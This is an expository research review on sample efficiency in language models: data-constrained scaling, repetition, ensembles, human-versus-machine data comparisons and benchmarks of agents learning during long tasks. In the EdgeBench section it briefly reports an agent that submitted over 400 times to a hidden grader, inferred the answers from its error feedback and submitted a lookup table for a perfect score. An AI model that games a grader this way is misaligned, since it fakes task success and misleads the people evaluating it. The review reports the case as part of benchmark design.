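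The formula also treats the two penalties as independent, so extra text should reduce the loss equally for small and large networks. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested this with networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 million to 400 million distinct tokens. Extra text helped large networks more, which also means that enlarging a network helps less when text is scarce. The formula therefore probably overstates how much text a larger network can replace.

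Xu and colleagues propose a formula in which the two shortages interact:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

U is the number of distinct tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the limit on performance shifts from size to data. They fitted this formula and the older one to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for the new formula and 0.031 for the old one. *Skaling* (2026) reports that another formula linking size and data also extrapolated better in most of its tests.

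Even a correct formula would describe only one way of training. Hoffmann and colleagues' version assumes that every token is new, so it sets no limit on what repetition or a different learning method could achieve.

### Repeating the text

According to *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated text was nearly as useful as new text for up to about four epochs, after which its value declined. Four epochs take the same compute as one pass through four times as much text. Repetition can therefore reduce the amount of text needed by almost three quarters with little extra compute.

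With too many epochs, a network starts to overfit, memorising its training text and predicting new text less well. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, observed this when they trained a 300-million-parameter network repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Larger networks also overfit. Even with the number of epochs tuned for each size, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million.

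The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. This makes memorising harder, because a parameter stays large only if the examples keep pushing it up. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest networks needed 3.2. With weight decay tuned for each size, the loss kept falling up to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the compute-optimal size for that much text.

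A 300-million-parameter network trained with stronger weight decay reached a loss of 3.57, compared with 3.75 for the best network of any size with ordinary weight decay. According to the study's fitted curves, this improvement is equivalent to training on about 1.5 times as much text. The ordinary method needed 2.09 times as much text to match a 1.4-billion-parameter network trained with stronger weight decay. Stronger weight decay adds no computation to each training update, but finding the right setting takes many trial runs.

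### Combining several networks

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three networks, each with 300 million parameters, had a lower loss than they estimated for a single network of unlimited size. One explanation is that each network learns a different subset of the useful patterns in the text.

Their best ensemble, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters, needed 3.75 times less text than the ordinary method. Each member trained for about twice as many epochs as the best single network, so the ensemble used about ten times as much compute as that network but reduced the text needed by a further factor of only 1.8.

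The study's best-known figure, a 5.17-fold saving, is for an unlimited number of networks of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues extrapolated it from ensembles of up to five. Their curves suggest the saving would stay about the same with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. The largest models train on tens of trillions.

An ensemble also takes more compute to run, because every member has to process each token. Distillation can reduce this compute. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over a single network. More surprisingly, a new network outperformed its teacher when the teacher was a single network of the same size.

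They also report a 17.5-fold saving in data for further training on mathematics. Ensembles trained on 4 billion tokens averaged up to 40.6 percent across three tests, while one network trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2. However, much of the apparent saving may come from better settings. The larger run kept its original settings, while using smaller batches (fewer examples per update) had already raised the score of a single network trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5.

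### Hiding some of the tokens

Diffusion language models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random, instead of predicting the next token. Each epoch hides different tokens, which makes the text harder to memorise. Two papers from 2025 reported that these models beat next-token models when text is scarce.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this result with 257-million-parameter networks and 100 million tokens. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. Much stronger weight decay lowered the loss to 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary model. A diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound on its true loss, so this small lead is weak evidence that the ordinary model is better. Most of the diffusion models' earlier advantage came from comparing them with ordinary models that were overfitting.

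Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks to predict the next token from both the original text and a copy with some tokens hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but roughly doubled the compute per update. The largest network's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, rose 10 percentage points, but from 45 percent, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

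### A contest with 100 million tokens

*NanoGPT Slowrun* reverses the rules of the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss wins.

Mandal and colleagues' method for this contest, q0, trains a network of 1.8 billion parameters in two-epoch cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the network away from its previous solution, and ends with a low one, which lets it settle. q0 saves a copy of the network after every cycle, and each later copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. It then uses a small set of unused text to set each copy's weight in the combined prediction.

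The contest measures data efficiency by comparing each loss with those of ordinary nanochat models trained on different amounts of text. The gains for one and four epochs below come from applying the same comparison to losses reported in the paper.

| Method | Total epochs | Loss | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 3.80 | 2.3× |
| One network | 4 | 3.37 | 4.0× |
| Eight separate networks | 256 | 3.05 | 10× |
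| q0 | 256 | 3.00 | 12× |
| q0 | 960 | 2.99 | 12.9× |

The gain was already 2.3-fold after a single epoch, so part of every figure comes from a larger network and a better training recipe rather than from repetition. The gains from further epochs shrink quickly, and the last 704 raised data efficiency by only about 8 percent.

Better methods can achieve the same saving with much less training. q0 matched the eight separate networks after about 56 epochs instead of 256. Its best version at 256 epochs still takes a lot of computation to run because it combines 128 copies, but eight copies were enough to match the separate networks after 67 epochs.

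### Making practice text

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, generates new documents from the training text. The method finds pairs of documents on related subjects and trains a model to write one from the other. That model generates new documents from the existing ones, and the final network trains on both the existing and the new documents. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it can miss ideas that appear in several of them in different forms.

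Yang and colleagues trained networks with 3 billion and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens, far more than the other experiments here used. With the same number of training tokens, their method beat simply repeating the text. It achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much distinct text.

If accuracy rises in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text, 60 percent of the improvement is worth 20^0.6, or about six times as much text. The saving is less than 12-fold because each additional document usually helps less than the one before. The method also needs compute to find related documents and to train and run the model that writes new ones. It uses an existing model to find the pairs, which brings in some outside information.

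In 2026, Lee and colleagues trained networks on cellular automata before training them on any language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change step by step according to a rule about their neighbours. Each example used a different random rule, so the network had to work out the rule from earlier steps to predict later ones.

After about 160 million tokens of this practice, networks learned from text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as networks that started from scratch. Practice on automata worked better than practice on ten times as many tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which pass information between tokens. This suggests that the networks had learned a general way to find and use patterns rather than facts about language.

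### The BabyLM contests

The BabyLM Challenge, launched in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. According to *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the 2026 rules cap the total words processed at ten times these limits. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the standard tracks do not limit compute, so entrants can still use larger networks.

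*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the first contest's winning models beat Llama 2 in the contest's own evaluation, although Llama 2 had trained on vastly more text. The evaluation focused on grammar and language understanding, and measured little of the factual knowledge that a model gains from reading more.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that some entries in the contest's Strict track outperformed the best methods of earlier years. In the Strict-Small track, the winner on language tasks learned by filling in hidden tokens, and adjusted which tokens it hid as training went on.

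Adding images or interaction to training has helped less than the comparison with children might suggest. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no entry combining images with text beat the organisers' own baselines. Models that learned through interaction did not beat the best models in the Strict track either. For 2026, the organisers have merged the image and interaction tracks into the text tracks and added a multilingual track with English, Dutch and Chinese.

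### How much compute the savings cost

The last column below divides the increase in compute per distinct token by the saving in text. It shows roughly how much more compute each change takes than reaching the same result with more text would.

| Change | Saving in text | Compute per distinct token | Total compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs instead of one | Nearly 4× | 4× | Slightly over 1× |
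| Network ten times the optimal size (formula) | 3.5× | 10× | 2.9× |
| Adding copies with hidden tokens | 1.3× | About 2× | About 1.5× |
| Five networks instead of one | 1.8× | About 10× | About 6× |
| Slowrun: q0 for 56 epochs instead of one network for 4 | 2.5× | About 14× | About 6× |
| Slowrun: q0 for 960 epochs instead of 256 | 1.08× | 3.75× | About 3.5× |
| Cellular automata before text | 1.4× to 1.6× | Slightly over 1× | About 0.6× to 0.7× |

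Repeating text during training can reduce the amount needed by nearly three quarters with almost no downside, but further reductions have usually required several times more compute. The evidence therefore supports the claim that large gains in sample efficiency mostly come from using more compute, at least with the methods tested so far.

There are exceptions besides cellular automata. Stronger weight decay reduces the amount of text needed without increasing the compute per update. The NanoGPT speedrun records that needed fewer tokens also used less compute.

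*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training compute and performance. The 2025 findings describe the correlation as incomplete and suggest that some methods bring gains beyond those from extra compute.

The choice of experiments also makes compute look more necessary than it may be. Kim, Xu and their colleagues deliberately ignored how much compute they used, and using less doesn't improve an entrant's ranking in the Slowrun. These results show that more compute can improve sample efficiency, but they are weak evidence that large gains require a lot of it. A contest that limited both text and compute would test that more directly.

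## Comparisons between human and machine learners

The best entry in the NanoGPT Slowrun reduced the text it needed about 13-fold, but people appear to do far better. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference Patel calls close to a million-fold.

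### Counting words and tokens

Patel's figure for people is reasonable. Two thousand words an hour for 16 waking hours a day comes to 11.7 million words a year, or 210 million by age 18. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, reached the same yearly total from recordings of students, who spoke about 16,000 words a day. The researchers assumed that students heard as many words as they spoke, so half of the total is the person's own speech. They also calculated totals for two extreme cases, a person who watches television constantly and one who reads quickly for 16 hours a day. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives about 350 million words by college age.

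*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a recent open model family pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of them synthetic. The table compares that total with the human estimates, using the rate of 1.3 tokens per word from *Reading Without a Reader* (2026).

| Language met by about age 20 | Words | Model's tokens per human token |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, heard words only | 117 million | 145,000 |
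| Conversation, including own speech | 234 million | 72,000 |
| Estimate for college age | 350 million | 48,000 |
| Constant television | 545 million | 31,000 |
| Reading 16 hours a day | 2.1 billion | 8,000 |

For most people the ratio is therefore between 50,000 and 150,000. A ratio of a million would require a training set of about 200 trillion tokens. The ratio is smaller for older models: GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are only about 1,000 times what a 20-year-old has heard and said.

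Comparisons with children give ratios of a similar size or larger. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that children hear 42 million words between the ages of one and five, and *Reading Without a Reader* gives a range of 50 to 200 million by age 13. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares 10 million to 100 million words for young children with 1 trillion to 10 trillion for many current models.

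None of these ratios measures sample efficiency as defined earlier, because the two learners don't reach the same score on the same task. A large model learns dozens of languages and the contents of more books than anyone could read. On narrower tasks the gap can be much smaller, as the first BabyLM contest showed for grammar. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months of age. With more data, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

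### AlphaStar's years of play

In games, human and machine learners can be compared by hours of practice. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat a leading professional 5–0 in December 2018. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that its agents first imitated human games and then played one another, each for up to 200 years of real-time play. Vinyals and Silver, two of the program's developers, later said in a Q&A that this maximum was about 10 million games.

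A later version ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It used much more practice. Twelve learners ran for 44 days, each processing about 50,000 steps a second. They used every step twice, so about 25,000 of those steps were new, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of play on average:

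12 × 25,000 × 0.37 seconds × 44 days ≈ 13,400 years of play for each 44 days of training.

That total covers the whole league of agents. One learner accounts for about 1,100 years of it, roughly a thousand times the 10,000 hours a dedicated player might put in.

Almost all of this practice went into improving AlphaStar after it already ranked above 84 percent of players, a level it reached by imitating 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play. The recordings also contributed a lot to the later gains. In a smaller test, agents that never saw human games reached a rating of 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for imitation combined with practice.

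### Evolution as earlier training

AlphaStar did badly without human games to start from, and people don't start from nothing either. Evolution shaped the brain a person is born with, whereas a new network starts with random parameters. Counting only the experience a person gains in their own lifetime may therefore make the comparison unfair to the network.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows one byte for each of the genome's 3 billion letters. Two bits are enough to encode each letter, because there are only four possible letters, so the total is nearer 0.75 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at one byte per parameter.

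This is a good argument against the idea that humans inherit a store of facts, but a much weaker one against the idea that they inherit a few assumptions that speed up all later learning. Patel accepts that evolution may have found good settings and goals for learning. Experiments with video games give some idea of how much such assumptions help.

### Hiding what players already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that looked or responded differently but had the same underlying structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

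| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace pictures of objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Background textures hide where the player can stand or climb | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Background textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
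| Plain blocks, with decoys everywhere | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

Turning the game on its side and reversing the arrow keys each raised the time to about 3 minutes. In the original game nearly everyone went to the key first, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players reached it before the door. The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was, because many people gave up.

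Prior knowledge clearly matters, but these results don't show that people would learn like machines without it. The larger game was too hard for the agents, so there is no machine result to compare with the 20 minutes. In a simpler game, players needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 after the researchers replaced them, while a reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million either way. Replacing the pictures therefore cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. Some of the remaining advantage must also come from prior knowledge, since the players still knew that things fall and what arrow keys do.

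People's assumptions can also mislead them. In another game, 30 people headed straight for a princess and missed hidden rewards along the way. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program human-like concepts

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) took the opposite approach and built human-like assumptions into a program called EMPA. EMPA assumes from the start that a game contains different kinds of objects, that some of them move or chase others, and that an object can be pushed, destroyed or picked up when another touches it. It also assumes that the player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object falls to zero.

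EMPA writes its guess about the rules as a short program. It scores possible rules θ by how well they explain the states s that it has seen, given its actions a:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ).

It then uses the most probable rules as a simulator to plan its next moves. Early on, it makes many of these plans only to bring together two kinds of object it has never seen touch, because such contacts reveal the most about the rules.

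The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so the pictures gave no hints. EMPA's learning efficiency, a measure that combines how many levels a player completes with how few steps that takes, was within a factor of ten of the human level on 79 games. Double DQN, an older Atari agent, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA and the median person finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished the rest.

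The number of possible rules helps explain this speed. With ten kinds of object, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. Singling out one of them would take only about 125 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, the log₂ of that number. The language is also compact, so the small size of the genome would not prevent people from inheriting something like it.

However, EMPA had considerable help. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of having to interpret a screen, and the games were written in the same language it used for its guesses. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the world fits the program's assumptions less well. Prior knowledge also doesn't fully explain the result, because EMPA failed many of the games when they replaced its exploration with mostly random moves or removed parts of its planning.

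### What the senses add

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that this can make it misleading to compare their words with a model's tokens. Whether a child's senses supply more data than a large model's training set depends on the unit. Patel estimates that they supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than a large model's total. Measured in bits, the child receives more. If the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second, a 12-year-old with 200 million waking seconds has received 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. Storing 22 trillion tokens at 16 bits each takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, less than a fifth as much.

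Most of those visual bits are probably of little use, since one moment looks much like the next. Byrnes estimates that vision supplies more than 99 percent of the sensory data that reaches the brain, yet people blind from birth are as capable as anyone else except where sight itself is needed. Deafblind people are an even stronger example. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading encounter far fewer than 200 million words and are no less intelligent.

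This is strong evidence that the volume of sensory data isn't what makes people efficient. It leaves open whether acting on the world and getting a response matters, because blind and deaf people do that too. Studies of hearing children with deaf parents suggest that it does, since according to *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* they show that exposure to speech alone is not enough for a child to learn it. But the BabyLM entries that learned through images or interaction gained little, so if there is a benefit, researchers have not yet found how to give it to a language model.

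### The size of the brain

Larger networks need fewer samples, and the brain is very large. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) and that a leading model has about 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is about 20 times larger than that model and about 700,000 times larger than AlphaStar, which has 139 million parameters.

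Patel replies that, according to the loss formula, enlarging the network can cut the data needed by a factor of at most about seven to ten. With the corrected constants, a 20-fold increase in network size cuts it by a factor of about four. That would leave most of a 50,000-fold gap unexplained.

There are two possible objections to this reply. The first is that a synapse might be worth many parameters, but this objection is weak because the formula's limit applies however many parameters a model has. The second is that the formula describes only ordinary training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes training oversized networks with large parameter updates and strong regularization (pressure against memorising, such as weight decay), in the hope that they would abandon memorised answers and find more general solutions. Gwern calls the proposal speculative. The gains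 that Kim and colleagues got from unusually strong weight decay give it some support, but they were only about twofold.

### Learning a new skill after training

An adult who learns a new programming language already has decades of experience, so it may be fairer to compare them with a trained model that has a few examples in its prompt. Models often do well in this comparison, and can use an unfamiliar notation after seeing it once.

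Patel objects that trained models still need enormous amounts of data to master each skill. According to Patel, hundreds of experts write examples and marking guides for a single skill, whereas a person who already knows how to program doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Patel adds that a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would try it once or twice.

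Patel's evidence is mainly what data companies advertise for, not a test in which people and models learned the same skill to the same standard. Companies also pay for reliability across millions of users, which takes more examples than basic competence does. Still, developers probably wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on expert data if a few examples in the prompt were enough for models to do the job well.

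### Do children speed up?

The best direct evidence on the shape of human learning comes from Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*. Frank used repeated vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age t as

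P / (1 − P) ∝ t^κ.

If children gained the same amount from every word they heard, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when a child's age doubled. Estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lower end, doubling a child's age raises the odds about 1,500-fold. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo.

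Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and measured how quickly they learned each word. The models' values of κ were close to 1, both within a single training run and across separate models trained on increasing amounts of text.

This looks like a real difference, but the cause is uncertain. A three-year-old remembers more and processes information faster than a one-year-old, so part of the acceleration may come from brain growth rather than experience. The reports also count words that children say, which depends on their ability to speak. And models this small may be a poor guide to larger ones. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* trained models on the language of individual children and tested them on the language of other children. A simple program that counts five-word sequences reproduced much of the pattern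 in the models' scores.

### Three readings, and how to tell them apart

Byrnes thinks current AI lacks an important algorithm. Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a learner driver's 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving system's mileage, because the learner also has years of experience of the world. But nobody knows a general algorithm that could take in 18 years of varied experience, then 30 hours of lessons, and drive as well as a person. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could be trained to human level on a single gaming graphics chip, basing this mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does and less on sample efficiency.

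Others think unequal starting points and the size of the brain explain most of the gap in sample efficiency between humans and machines. Developers also had little reason to use text sparingly while there was plenty of it. If this is right, larger networks, world models and replay could close much of the remaining gap, but they would use more computation.

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve. This is close to Byrnes's view, since a different curve presumably requires a different method of learning. Patel's conclusion doesn't imply that the method would take little compute to run.

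Testing people and models after several different amounts of practice would help to separate a head start from a different curve. If earlier experience is worth T extra samples, the data penalty after D samples is

B / (D + T)^β,

and the advantage fades as D grows, as it did in the Python experiment by Hernandez and colleagues. A learner on a steeper curve has a larger exponent, so its advantage grows with practice. Frank's results fit the second pattern, at least for first words. Adults learning a new language would be a better test, because their brains are no longer maturing. The models in such a test would also have to be large, since a small network stops improving early and makes any rival's advantage appear to grow.

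A more direct test would be to train a brain-sized network on a human-sized amount of data, using today's methods and as many passes as were useful. One pass over 270 million tokens with 100 trillion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of Kimi K2's pretraining. Memory would be a harder problem, because the parameters alone would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each. Adding 100 billion tokens of sights and sounds would raise the compute for one pass to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the network then learned new skills about as quickly as a person, size and starting point would be enough to explain the gap. If it still needed thousands of times more practice, Byrnes and Patel would be right that something is missing. Whether Byrnes was also right about the gaming chip would depend on how much compute the method that eventually worked needed.

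## How fast trained agents learn during a task

A trained model can improve at a task while its parameters stay fixed, most simply by learning in context from a few examples in its prompt. Agents now work on one task for hours and produce most of the examples they learn from by trying things and observing the results.

### How an agent improves with fixed parameters

A language model's output depends on its parameters and its context, the text it receives as input. An agent's context includes its earlier actions and their results, so an error message from one attempt can change the next. Because the context is limited in length, agents also save notes, programs and partial results in files and read them later. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, controls how much of this record the model receives at each step.

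In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how much a record of earlier rounds helps an agent, using 20 text games they wrote with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each agent played a game five or ten times. When the model Kimi K3 kept no record of earlier rounds, its score rose by only 0.3 points between the first rounds and the last. With the full record in its context, its score rose by 16.9 points. Asking Kimi K3 to condense its experience into lessons or rules helped less than the full record did.

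Retained experience can also help more than further training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on several series of related tasks, such as repairs to a single software project. The model succeeded 28.8 percent of the time with no memory of earlier tasks and 49.4 percent with earlier attempts in its context. Also updating its parameters with GRPO raised this only to 51.6 percent. The experiment covered one small model, so the relative gains could differ for larger ones.

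### Twelve hours on one task

The largest study of learning during a task is *EdgeBench* (2026), from Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance. Its 134 tasks cover science, software engineering, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded a time. Agents worked on each task for at least 12 hours, for a total of about 38,000 hours of interaction.

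An agent can run its own tests any number of times. To get an official score, it submits its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns limited feedback. The system also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result.

Even when the tests are hidden, an agent can learn how to exploit the grader instead of how to do the task. During development, one agent made more than 400 submissions on a fluid-flow problem and used the reported errors to work out the hidden answers. Its lookup table got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best submission that modelled the physics scored 0.165. The researchers revised or removed the tasks where they found such tricks.

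They then averaged each model's best score so far over all the tasks, and fitted

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

S(t) is the average score after t hours. S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and β sets how sharply the score rises around that time. The role of β is easier to see in the equivalent form

S / (S_max − S) = (t/t_mid)^β.

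The left side is the ratio of points gained to points still available. Every doubling of the time multiplies this ratio by 2^β.

The published scores after 2, 4 and 8 hours are enough to estimate all three values for a model. The 12-hour score is then a check on those estimates.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores after 2, 4 and 8 hours | 39.0, 45.7, 49.8 | 36.8, 42.1, 46.3 |
| S_max | 54 | 56 |
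| t_mid | 50 minutes | 44 minutes |
| β | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| Predicted score after 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.2 |
| Actual score after 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 |

On this estimate, Opus 4.8 reaches 27 points, half its ceiling, after 50 minutes. Each doubling of the time multiplies its ratio of points gained to points still available by about 2.1, compared with 1.6 for GPT-5.5. The two models have similar ceilings and midpoints, so the higher β explains Opus 4.8's lead at 12 hours. The curve also implies strongly diminishing returns, since another 12 hours would add only about 1.5 points to Opus 4.8's score.

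*EdgeBench* reports that the formula accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation in the average curves. This close fit is limited evidence for the formula, because a best score so far can never fall and an average of hundreds of such curves is bound to be smooth. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well. It is better evidence that curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores with a typical error of less than one point.

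The researchers explain the shape by assuming that progress depends on both what the agent has already achieved and what is left to achieve. If x is the share of the ceiling reached so far, then

dx / d(ln t) = βx(1 − x).

Progress starts slowly because the agent has little to build on. It speeds up once the agent has, for example, a working program, which makes the remaining faults much easier to find. It slows again when few points are left to gain. Single tasks rarely follow this curve, and many have long plateaus and sudden jumps.

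### A doubling every three months

To compare models of different ages, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which all the models scored similarly at the first attempt, about 7 points on average. They defined learning speed as the points gained in two hours. This speed rose roughly 8-fold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to a line fitted to the two fastest learners at each date, it doubled about every three months.

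The 8-fold rise implies a faster rate than the fitted line does. It amounts to three doublings in 221 days, or one every 2.4 months, whereas the line's rate of one doubling every three months would give a rise of a little over fivefold. The rates differ because the 8-fold figure uses only two models, and a fitted line need not pass through either. GPT-5-Codex must lie below the line, or GPT-5.5 above it, or both. Over a year, the two-model rate would give a gain of about 31-fold, and the fitted rate about 16-fold. The fitted rate is safer because it depends less on any one model.

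More frequent submissions do not appear to explain the trend. Newer GPT models submitted more often, but newer models in other families did not. A larger share of the later models' submissions improved on the best score so far. That share is an imperfect measure of learning because it ignores the size of each improvement. In the 12-hour runs on all 134 tasks, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of improving submissions but scored well below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

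A rising best score could also come from luck, since more attempts give more chances of a good result. *EdgeBench* therefore compared one continuous 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs, using Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The 12-hour run scored 43.0, and the best of the two-hour runs scored 36.1. This is good evidence that earlier work helps, but the benefit may not all come from learning, because restarting also discards unfinished work, which would hurt even an agent that had learned nothing.

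A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours with a one-million-token window than with a 200,000-token window. After 12 hours, the difference was 4.4 points.

### Counting actions instead of hours

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a measure closer to sample efficiency. The benchmark, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, has 135 small games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model's reasoning between moves is not counted, however long it is.

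If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI system takes a actions, its score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 percent. Later levels count for more.

The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, so it describes successful players rather than typical ones. It comes from a study of 458 members of the public, described in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. At least two people solved each game, but on the 25 public games, players finished only 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent).

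AI scores rose from almost nothing to the human level within six months. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
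| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, one version of GPT-6 took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure it learned the games from less experience than successful human players did.

Part of the rise came from a change of harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning, but 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The March tests used a minimal set-up much closer to the notes-only harness. Even so, an increase from below 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months is very large.

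The scoring rules also make the change look more sudden than it was. A run ends when the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so completing a level earns at least 4 percent and failing earns nothing. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game, they generally need about as many actions as people. The early scores therefore mostly reflect games the models never worked out, rather than games they learned a hundred times more slowly.

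Some of the early failures may have come from misreading the grid. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) introduced 70 games that use only short lines of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 steps on the levels that both it and people beat, while people averaged 49, although the same model had scored just 0.40 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The researchers also translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini beat all five in about as many steps as people.

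*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game with a specially designed harness. But such a harness might supply the help a model needs to interpret the grid. Perception also cannot explain Gemini's failures on the text games, of which it won only 18. It won 69 when Battleday and colleagues told it the rules, so the hard part was discovering them.

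### Knowledge, speed and learning

Neither benchmark separates learning during a task from prior knowledge. *EdgeBench* controls for prior knowledge by choosing tasks on which models get similar first scores, but two models can do equally badly at first and still differ in prior knowledge. The newer one may have trained on more tasks of the same kind, which would help it choose what to try next.

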